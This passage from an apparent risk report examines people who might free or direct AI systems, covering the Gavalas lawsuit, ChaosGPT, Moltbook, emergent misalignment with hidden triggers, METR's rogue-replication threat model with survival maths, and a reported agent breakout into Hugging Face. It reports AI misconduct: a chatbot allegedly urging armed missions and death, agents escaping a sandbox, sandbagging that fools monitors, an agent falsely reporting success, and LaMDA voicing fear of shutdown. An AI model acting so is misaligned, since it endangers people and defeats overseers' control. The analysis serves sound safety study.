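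Counting is harder still because people use the label for different beliefs. The philosopher Émile Torres, who also devised the doomsday-button test, objects to it altogether, arguing in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that it obscures a larger group in Silicon Valley. These people want "posthumans" to take over from our species, but they want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres considers both groups a threat to humanity as it is now, but they differ sharply when it comes to deliberate release. People who hope to live forever with the help of a superintelligence need it to do what they want, so a misaligned AI could ruin their plans.

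The investor Peter Thiel is an example of how easily a listener can misjudge someone's position. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether humanity should survive, then said yes, but explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically. Musk's position is even harder to determine. In April 2026 he told a jury that Page's indifference to human extinction was insane. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us. The post could also mean that it is better for humanity to leave something behind than nothing.

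### From belief to secret release

Believing that succession would be good but that people might prevent it could motivate someone to release an AI secretly, whereas someone who thinks succession is inevitable can wait for it. Successionists, in Vox's description, think it wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values, which is what most AI companies are trying to do. A believer who expected those companies to succeed might conclude that they were about to make humanity's successors permanent servants. Waiting would then no longer seem safe to him, and he would no longer accept the argument about ten years in a billion.

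Sutton's comparison with slavery could push such a person further than his forecast could. Most people now admire those who broke the law to help slaves escape, and anyone who sincerely believed that an AI was a slave could see himself in the same role without any theory of cosmic evolution. Sutton himself doesn't draw this conclusion and talks about cooperation instead. The animal rights movement may give a rough idea of what to expect from such a moral cause. The great majority of its supporters campaign, donate or change what they eat, while a few have broken into laboratories and fur farms. When some of them opened the cages on mink farms, many of the mink soon died and the survivors preyed on local wildlife. Someone who freed an AI would have even less idea what it would do.

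He would also have to believe that the particular AI he could reach deserved to take over. He can't learn that from reading Moravec or from the AI's good test results. If he discussed his choice openly, other successionists might tell him that he had picked a poor candidate. If he plans in secret, he won't hear such objections, and he might not think of them himself if he faces a deadline, such as a company's planned retirement of a model.

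For most believers in succession, building AI lawfully looks like a better way to get what they want. An AI company gives them a salary, colleagues and far more computing power than they could hide, and each model it trains is likely to be more capable than the last. A stolen model would have to run on whatever hardware its accomplice could find, and it would soon fall behind newer ones. If people noticed it, governments might impose restrictions that delayed succession by decades. Sutton can pursue his hopes in public, with investors watching. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his plan with Khurram Javed for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. If they succeed, an escaped AI of that kind would be cheap to run and hard to find by its electricity use, whatever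 its designers intended.

The lawful route is also dangerous. A guest on a 2026 podcast, summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, argued that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs strongly influence decisions affecting everyone. An executive who thought human control was a form of prejudice could lawfully act on that belief by arguing against a safeguard in a meeting or giving an AI more authority every year. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses successionism as an ideology that might persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals. It notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, and mentions Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion around an AI godhead. A society persuaded to hand over power would lose control openly, perhaps even by vote, without any terrorism or theft.

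The comparison between the two routes would change if governments permanently banned advanced AI. De Garis imagined his war because he thought one side would try to stop the other permanently. A believer who expected such a ban might decide that a stolen model was the only successor he would ever get. Releasing it would still violate Sutton's condition that change be voluntary. Under Faggella's condition, he would first have to show that the model was worthy, and there is not yet an agreed test for whether an AI is conscious.

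## The Gavalas case: people who act for a chatbot they believe is conscious

Sutton objects in principle to treating AI systems as slaves. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who worked in his father's debt relief business in Florida, seems to have believed that one particular AI was a captive he had to free. According to a lawsuit, on 29 September 2025 he drove about an hour and a half to a storage centre near Miami International Airport, carrying knives, to help Google's chatbot Gemini get a body. He killed himself three days later. This may be the closest recorded case to an armed attempt to release an AI, although nothing he could have done in Miami would have released one.

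### What the lawsuit alleges

Gavalas's father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Most of what follows comes from his complaint, as reported in detail in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*.

Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping advice and travel plans. On 12 August he tried the voice version, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told the chatbot it was "way too real". The next day Google gave the chatbot a memory of past conversations, and two days after that Gavalas upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription, which included the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The chatbot began to talk as though they were in love, and by September it was calling him its husband.

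According to the complaint, Gavalas never asked for this persona, called Xia. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that he chose the name, but AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* says the chatbot began calling itself Xia. This matters because Google's defence depends partly on how much of the story Gavalas wrote.

According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the chatbot allegedly claimed to be a "fully-sentient" artificial superintelligence, and Gavalas believed he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity". It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service, and it offered to find him an arms dealer. When he sent it a photo of a licence plate, it claimed to have traced the car to the agents.

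His first mission was to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot from the airport and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle and kill any witnesses. The Miami Herald reported that the robot was to be Gemini's body, but *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), a report for TIME, says Gavalas was supposed to destroy it. The storage centre existed, but no truck came and the chatbot called the mission off. On 1 October it sent him back for a medical mannequin that it described as its body, but he couldn't get into the room. It then presented death as a way for them to be together. He wrote that he was terrified of dying, and according to the complaint the chatbot kept encouraging him. He died on 2 October, 51 days after their first voice conversation.

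### What other evidence supports, and Google's answer

Police and court records show that Gavalas was in trouble with the law before he started using the chatbot. Chow reports that police arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, who had asked for a divorce. He pleaded not guilty, and in September prosecutors agreed to drop the case if he stayed away from her and from weapons. On 19 September police cited him for driving with an expired licence, which broke the agreement. He had good reason to worry about the authorities, which may have made a story about federal agents easier to believe. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas had no history of mental illness.

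The evidence about the conversations is less complete, because the complaint quotes selected messages without full transcripts. The Decoder reports that the *Wall Street Journal* has seen chat transcripts, so the quoted messages are probably real, but the public cannot see what Gavalas typed before each one. News reports of his trips to the storage centre also rely mainly on the complaint.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas many times that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also says that Google designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that its models are not perfect. A spokesperson told reporters that the conversations were a long fantasy role play. But according to the complaint, Gavalas once asked whether they were role-playing, and the chatbot said no and called his question a "classic dissociation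 response". These accounts could both be true if Gavalas began a role play and later lost track of the fact that it was one.

Gavalas believed he was talking to a conscious AI, so reminding him that Gemini was an AI would not have changed that belief. This weakens Google's point that Gemini identified itself as an AI.

The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that the company never restricted it. It blames the product's design, claiming that Google built Gemini to "never break character", as quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. Court Watch reporter Peter Beck writes that, according to Google's motion to dismiss the case, Gemini tried at one point to end the conversation over concerns for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misunderstood him.

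The case has not reached trial. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google filed a further reply in support of its motion to dismiss in July 2026. Google argued that nobody can sue over a hazard that consists of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech also covers the use of tools like Gemini. If the judge agrees, the case could end without any finding about what happened. Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, described the case as open and unproven in a newsletter later that month.

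### A motive without access

If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas was an AI sympathiser who was prepared to kill. Like Boko Haram, though, he had a subscription and no copy of the model, and putting a robot or a mannequin in his car would not have moved Gemini off Google's computers. The plan endangered anyone near the storage centre that night, and the truck's driver might have died had it arrived, but Google could still have switched Gemini off.

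Edelson, who is arguing a client's case, told Fortune (2026) that AI is "sending people on real-world missions". His allegation describes something the 2023 government paper left out. In the paper, a person who already has a motive instructs an AI, whereas Gavalas's motive seems to have formed during the conversations, and the chatbot gave the instructions. Ingram compares this to how an intelligence officer recruits an agent, by finding out what someone lacks, supplying it, and then asking for larger and larger favours. He points out that Gavalas had no recruiter, cell, forum or manifesto, so the usual counter-terrorism tools had nothing to target.

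Ingram says the chatbot may have given Gavalas the belief. That goes beyond the evidence, since the transcripts might show the two of them building it together. The model also need not have had a plan of its own. A system that continues a thriller convincingly will produce orders, enemies and deadlines. The missions make more sense as fiction than as strategy, because they depended on a truck that did not exist. A capable AI that was trying to escape would ask for something its helper could do, such as opening an account in his own name. Gavalas might well have agreed, since he paid $250 a month and twice drove to Miami.

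### Chail, Lemoine and the GPT-4o campaigns

Jaswant Singh Chail, the 19-year-old with the crossbow at Windsor Castle, exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan to kill the Queen wise. The court that sentenced him to nine years in October 2023 heard that he thought of Sarai as an angel and expected to join her after death, as Gavalas later did with Xia. But Chail's stated aim was revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops fired on an Indian crowd. He had also tried to get close to the royal family through jobs in the armed forces before he downloaded the app. The chatbot encouraged a plan he already had, but he was not acting on its behalf.

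Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, acted on a chatbot's behalf without violence. He tested LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, and concluded that it was sentient. In their conversations, LaMDA produced text saying that it feared being turned off and that this would be like death. Lemoine said that it wanted researchers to ask its consent before experimenting on it, and that it had asked for a lawyer, so he invited one to talk to it. In June 2022 he took the story to the *Washington Post* and published an edited transcript. Google said that its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim, and dismissed him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules.

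Unlike Gavalas, Lemoine worked at the company that held the model, and he believed that it was a person whose wishes the company was ignoring. He used his position to argue with his managers and then to tell the public. Nobody has suggested that he tried to copy LaMDA. His case shows that sincerely believing a model is a captive mind can lead an insider to go to a newspaper, but we can't predict from one man's restraint what another employee would do.

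Many more people objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, whose warm manner had won it devoted users. In August 2025 the company replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, but after an outcry restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, probably several hundred thousand people. Users signed petitions, posted under the hashtag #keep4o and cancelled subscriptions. Some wrote about losing a friend or partner, while others had simply liked the model for writing.

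Some campaigners asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. If the company had agreed, it could never have recalled the model, so the request faintly resembles an attempt at deliberate release. But publishing the weights would have been lawful, AI researchers often make similar requests, and OpenAI was free to refuse.

### Personas that ask users to spread them

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes Reddit users who posted on behalf of chatbot personas, a pattern she noticed from about April of that year. Most of the personas came from GPT-4o. They wrote about mysticism and spirals and claimed to have woken up. The users often described themselves and the chatbot as a pair. They posted texts intended to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, saved material they hoped to use to revive their own, and campaigned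 for AI rights.

Lopez calls the personas parasitic because some of them seemed to harm their users while getting those users to spread them. The model need not intend this. Chain letters spread in a similar way, because the versions that persuade people to copy them survive. If some personas happen to ask users to share them and others don't, readers will mostly come across those that ask.

Lopez's evidence comes from public posts that she found and interpreted, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and some of the posters may have been role-playing. The users also spread only text. Someone who pastes it into another chatbot gets a model that talks in a similar way, but that model still runs on a company's servers, behind whatever safeguards the company has. Her account is therefore better evidence that people will work for a persona than that a persona can escape. That willingness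 could matter more if the persona belonged to an agent that could use money and computers.

### From attachment to action

Someone who breaks the law for a chatbot probably reaches that point in stages. He becomes attached to it, comes to believe it has a mind, and decides that somebody is confining or threatening it. Then it asks for help, or he feels a duty to help without being asked. The order can vary. Lemoine seems to have started out convinced that LaMDA had a mind. The table shows how closely each case fits this pattern.

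| | Attachment | Belief in a mind | Confined or threatened? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas (as alleged) | Romantic | Yes | Held captive | Two trips to a storage centre, with knives |
| Chail | Romantic | Thought it was an angel | No | Planned a killing for another reason |
| Lemoine | Regarded it as a friend | Yes | Studied without its consent | Found a lawyer, went to the press |
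| GPT-4o campaigners | Often strong | Some of them | Facing retirement | Petitions and protests |
| Users Lopez describes | Often strong | Often | Sometimes, by deletion or updates | Spread texts, argued for AI rights |

Researchers know most about **attachment**. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have sought it out. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people.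 OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure.

Belief that a chatbot has a mind is much more common than strong attachment to one. *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67 per cent gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences, though giving it some chance is much weaker than being convinced. People who used it more often rated the chance higher. A larger survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found in 2023 that one American adult in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. Nearly all of these people go on living normally.

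There is less research on the **belief that a chatbot is confined or threatened**. The threat may be real. GPT-4o's users were right that OpenAI was about to take it away, and when Replika removed erotic role play from its companions in 2023, many customers grieved as if someone they knew had changed overnight. Believing that a chatbot is captive takes more of a story, because its makers always meant it to run on a server. In Gavalas's case, the chatbot allegedly supplied that story, including who the enemies were.

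The best experiment on the **request for help** used a small robot. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting Persons from Switching the Robot Off?*, told participants that they could turn the robot off after a session with it. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent. Some of the thirteen said that they felt sorry for it, or that it had asked. The plea changed people's behaviour after only minutes with the robot. But leaving a robot on in a university laboratory carries no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show who would risk prison.

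No study covers that last step from sympathy to crime, and Gavalas is almost the only case. The numbers above suggest that it is very rare. Even if a thousand of the 1.2 million strongly attached ChatGPT users had secretly tried to free the chatbot, more than 99.9 per cent would not have. A thousand attempts would still be a serious problem if any of them could give someone access to a capable model, and the chance of that depends far more on the companies' security than on how users feel about the chatbot.

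### Crisis, protest and scholarship

The second international report warns about people who might remove an AI's restrictions for ethical reasons. This description could fit three groups, which need quite different treatment.

People in a mental crisis, as Gavalas seems to have been, are a danger mainly to themselves and sometimes to people nearby. They need a chatbot that stops playing along, a company that acts on its own warnings, and a relative or doctor who notices. Calling Gavalas a threat actor may be accurate for the night he waited with a knife for a truck, but it would have been little help in August, when he was lonely and talking to a chatbot on his phone.

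Attached users who protest are customers complaining about a product, and some of them are also mourning. A security team that put the #keep4o petitioners on a watch list would collect hundreds of thousands of names and learn almost nothing, because attachment to a chatbot is so common and the crime so rare. The list might also make the crime more likely. Petitioners have some reason to think that asking works, because they got a model back for a few months starting in August 2025, but they would have less reason to ask if it got them investigated.

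The third group is scholars who argue that AI systems could have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including the philosopher David Chalmers, argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI in the near future. They do not claim that any existing system is conscious. They ask companies to acknowledge the question, assess their models for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies. These steps happen inside the companies, with their consent, and would be impossible with a model that nobody controlled. Releasing an AI into hiding could also be bad for the AI, since a stranger could copy, alter or mistreat it without anyone knowing.

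Someone could still use their arguments to justify a theft. A frightened employee might read that a model could be conscious, learn that his company plans to retire it, and conclude that he has to act. But that would not make the scholars suspects, just as philosophers who write about animals are not suspects when activists raid fur farms. Treating questions about AI consciousness as suspicious would mainly discourage employees from raising them openly, as Lemoine did, and open discussion gives a company its best chance to answer them. Companies can also reduce the motive for theft. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists, which gives employees less reason to fear that retiring a model means destroying it.

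### What would show a risk of unlawful release

Evidence of a real risk would come from what people do. The clearest sign would be someone trying to obtain a model's weights, or another person's credentials, for the model's sake. If an employee who had argued for a model's rights began copying files unrelated to his job, the copying would be the reason to pay attention. A group that raised money for servers to keep an AI running after its owner had ordered it to stop would also deserve attention for what it did. Threats against the staff who retire models would be a police matter whatever the motive.

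Other behaviour looks similar but is weak evidence of danger. A grieving user who saves old conversations, or gives an open-weight model at home the personality of a companion he has lost, can still close the program. That would change if he gave it money and tools and told it to keep running even against his wishes, the instruction Bengio described in 2025. Investigators could also check whether requests from chatbots are becoming more practical. If chat logs began to show requests from personas for accounts, payments or passwords, and users supplying them, this would be stronger evidence of danger than any number of petitions.

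## ChaosGPT: an agent told to destroy humanity, and what one could do now

In April 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The user called the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of it at work. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, by the next day the agent had achieved only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

### How ChaosGPT worked

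ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, free software released shortly before. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Auto-GPT turned one into an agent by running it in a loop. In each round, the program sent the model its goals, a list of available commands and notes on what had happened so far. The model replied with a plan and its next command, and the program carried out the command and added the result to the notes. The commands let the agent browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which ran on OpenAI's own service.

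The user gave the model the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Besides destroying humanity, its goals were to dominate the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user also switched on continuous mode, in which the agent keeps running until it reaches its goals or somebody closes the program.

The agent first planned to find the most destructive weapons available. A web search turned up an article on the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the agent tweeted about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a second GPT-3.5 agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to trick the second agent into ignoring its instructions. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching the web.

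Agents at the time handled long tasks badly and tended to repeat their mistakes. Even a better planner with the same tools would not have got much further, because a web browser and a Twitter account are not enough to obtain a hydrogen bomb. ChaosGPT had hostile goals, but it was never out of control, because its user and OpenAI could each have stopped it.

Both agents in the video ran on GPT-3.5, yet one refused to research weapons while the other, playing a villain, had already planned to use them. A safeguard that depends on the model refusing can fail when a user gives the model a different role.

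The user was probably joking or showing off new software, because someone who seriously wanted to kill everyone would be unlikely to post a video of the attempt on its first day. But an agent carries out an instruction in the same way whether or not the user meant it. The invented calculation about chatbot users earlier in this report started with 120 people who want humanity dead. Far more people would type such an instruction for fun, and if an agent could ever carry it out, the calculation should include them too.

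### Moltbook and the agents of 2026

In early 2026 many people began running agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and messaging accounts. On 28 January a forum called Moltbook opened for these agents, where humans were allowed only to watch. Within days its agents had apparently founded a religion and called for human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* describes one such call, a manifesto titled "Total Purge" by an agent named Evil. The manifesto received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and another agent mocked it.

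Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this came from the agents themselves. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting should make the intervals less regular. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean, then classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the agents were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the anti-human manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

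A security breach happened to provide a check on the method. It took the forum offline for about 44 hours, and afterwards owners had to log their agents back in by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, against 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention. However, irregular timing only suggests that somebody intervened and doesn't show what they asked for. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and signs of promotion or other prompting in its posts.

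Most commentators thought findings like Li's debunked the extinction plots. Fortune (2026) reported that the plots appeared to be largely fake and that researchers saw the real danger in exposed passwords and malware. Learning that a person was behind a manifesto eases worries about hostile machines, but it is less reassuring about deliberate release, where the concern is that people will give agents hostile instructions. Moltbook suggests that some people will do so within days of getting the chance, mostly for attention. The upvotes are poor evidence of how many would, because about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, according to the security firm Wiz.

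These agents were more capable than ChaosGPT but still unreliable. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues with six OpenClaw agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. One agent, when asked to delete an email, wrecked its own mail program and reported the problem as solved. Others leaked secrets, and outsiders could take them over remotely. An agent that destroys its own tools would not keep running for long if people were trying to shut it down. The remote takeovers are more worrying, because someone with a harmful goal could redirect an agent whose owner had already given it passwords and a budget, instead of setting up his own.

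Another 2026 project has no hostile goal but comes closer to deliberate release. COAI Research's *Position* discusses Automaton, open-source software that its developer, Conway Research, describes as a self-improving, self-replicating AI agent that earns its own existence without needing a human. If it cannot pay its costs, it stops. These are the developer's own claims, and a program that can start copies of itself will not necessarily earn enough to keep them running. But Conway Research openly set out to build an agent that needs no owner, which ChaosGPT's user never attempted. It was motivated by enthusiasm for a new kind of internet, a motive missing from the government's 2023 list and both editions of the international report.

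### Giving an AI a harmful goal

The simplest way to make an AI pursue a harmful goal is to tell it to, as ChaosGPT's user did. A determined expert can get past an AI's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. In some areas, this now takes more effort. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

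Safeguards on biology are among the strongest, and the institute often found those on other subjects much easier to get past. Someone seeking directed loss of control would not need to mention weapons. They could tell an agent to stay running, earn money and ignore later orders, and parts of that request resemble what a business might ask of an agent that maintains its website.

The other way is to train the model further. This changes the model itself, so the goal no longer depends on instructions that someone could delete. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, discovered by accident how little training it can take to make a model hostile. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning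 it. The examples contained nothing about humanity or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised notorious dictators. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably the fairer figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

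Training on secure code did not produce the hostility, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a lesson on security. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the change, and it seems to matter that the assistant was deceiving someone. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The hostile answers also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have seen a normal model.

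The experiments are weaker evidence about goals than about attitudes. A model that praises dictators in one answer out of five, or one in seventeen, and answers the other questions normally is not carrying out a plan. As in Bengio's coin-collecting example, nobody had aimed for the result. A sympathiser would have no use for the erratic, sometimes malicious model this method produces, and an omnicidal actor would need one that works steadily towards his goal for months.

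Researchers also disagree about what the training changes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes it as eroding earlier safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, found that the flawed examples had strengthened patterns inside the model that correspond to a toxic character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect. If the second account is right, ordinary models already contain hostile characters learned from fiction and the internet, and a small amount of further training can bring one out.

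The Reddit users whom Lopez described passed personas between chatbots by hand, but a model may also pass one on without anyone prompting it to. IBTimes UK's *Unreleased OpenAI Model Developed Rogue 'Persona' That Refused To Be Bound* (2026) reports an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 and called extremely rare. During training, a model had to write a summary for a later instance of itself, and it inserted a rogue persona that rejected human rules. The later instance would read that text as part of its own notes.

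### What an escaped AI would need

ChaosGPT ran on its user's account. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work alone, considered what agents would need to operate without such an account. It imagined AI agents that nobody controls, which earn or steal money, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR looked for a barrier that would reliably keep the number of such agents small and found none that it considered decisive.

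Criminals already make billions of dollars by impersonating a colleague or supplier in emails and redirecting a payment. METR estimated that agents that took over 5 per cent of this fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents would then need processors, and they could not sign contracts because an AI is not a legal person, but METR thought shell companies would get them past basic identity checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated make up around a tenth of the world's capacity for running AI models. To survive, the agents could spread across many small, hidden groups of machines. After talking to experts, METR concluded that the authorities would probably struggle to find most of these groups.

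METR judged the legal and commercial barriers weak. The strong barrier was the agents' lack of ability, because all the estimates assume an AI that can compete with professional fraudsters, and no 2024 model could. METR gave the scenario less priority than some others because it was unclear that rogue agents would add much to the harm human criminals could do with the same models.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the requirements more formally. An agent can support itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs, which include running the model, renting servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper's examples suggest that this is harder than METR's fraud estimate implies. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One company claims that its model can run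 continuously for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. These figures are self-reported and come from different systems, but together they would leave an agent about $32 a week for all its other costs. In a test based on freelance jobs, including design and architecture, a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard.

Survival depends on a race. Qu and colleagues write that a family of agents persists when it starts new copies faster than defenders take them down:

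λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

This condition is necessary for survival but does not guarantee it, because a small family of copies can die out through bad luck. In the simplest mathematical model, where each copy multiplies and dies independently of the others, the chance that a family starting from one copy dies out is λ(takedown) / λ(spawn). If the agent copies itself twice as fast as defenders remove the copies, a family that starts from one copy still dies out half the time, but a family that starts from ten dies out only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). An accomplice who pays for the first ten servers would therefore greatly improve the AI's chance of surviving. However, the assumption of independence favours the AI. The copies all behave alike, so a cloud company that learned to recognise one could remove hundreds in an afternoon.

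Qu and colleagues expect early developers to share a wallet with their agents so that they can take a cut of the earnings. Developers could also stop the agents by withdrawing the funds. Only someone who cared more about freeing the agents or causing damage than about profit would give up that power.

They also note that ideological or malicious people may ignore the threat of legal liability, especially if releasing an agent costs little. They assume the AI keeps the goal its developer gave it, which both editions of the international report describe as direction by a person. They regard the prospect as near-term but admit that agents still accumulate errors over long tasks and often get worse when they try to modify themselves.

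### What tests of replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on many of the steps that METR described. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations that cover skills such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

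Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. A real escape would require every stage in sequence. An AI with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, and it would also have to avoid detection throughout. The tests are also easier than reality because UK AI Security Institute researchers ran them in a sealed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where they could. The researchers argue that a model which fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but they do not claim that a model which passes them can. In 2025 the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

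It also found no evidence that models try to copy themselves spontaneously. That is reassuring about accidents, but it has little bearing on directed loss of control, where somebody tells the model to do it. Likewise, the institute had not caught a model sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) unprompted, but models could do it on request, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. A person preparing a model for release could ask it to hide what it can do.

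The 60 per cent figure was more than a year old by October 2026, and agents had improved greatly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's at about three and a half minutes. GPT-4 was released a month before ChaosGPT and was stronger than the model ChaosGPT used. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports similar progress in hacking. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months,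 and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

Sixteen hours is enough to set up a server many times over. But an agent trying to survive for a year could do well for months and then make one mistake that exposes it. We can't infer much about how long a model could go without such a mistake from the horizon at which it fails half the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, without anyone telling them to, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was internally testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

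The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they turned a shared tool for storing software into a message board, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Early accounts had described one or two agents.

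Their aim was to do well in the evaluation. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses a separate METR study, suggests that models behave this way because developers reward them for convincing people that a problem is solved, and on very hard problems the models often look for a way to cheat. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face recorded 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the rest were enough to open a path.

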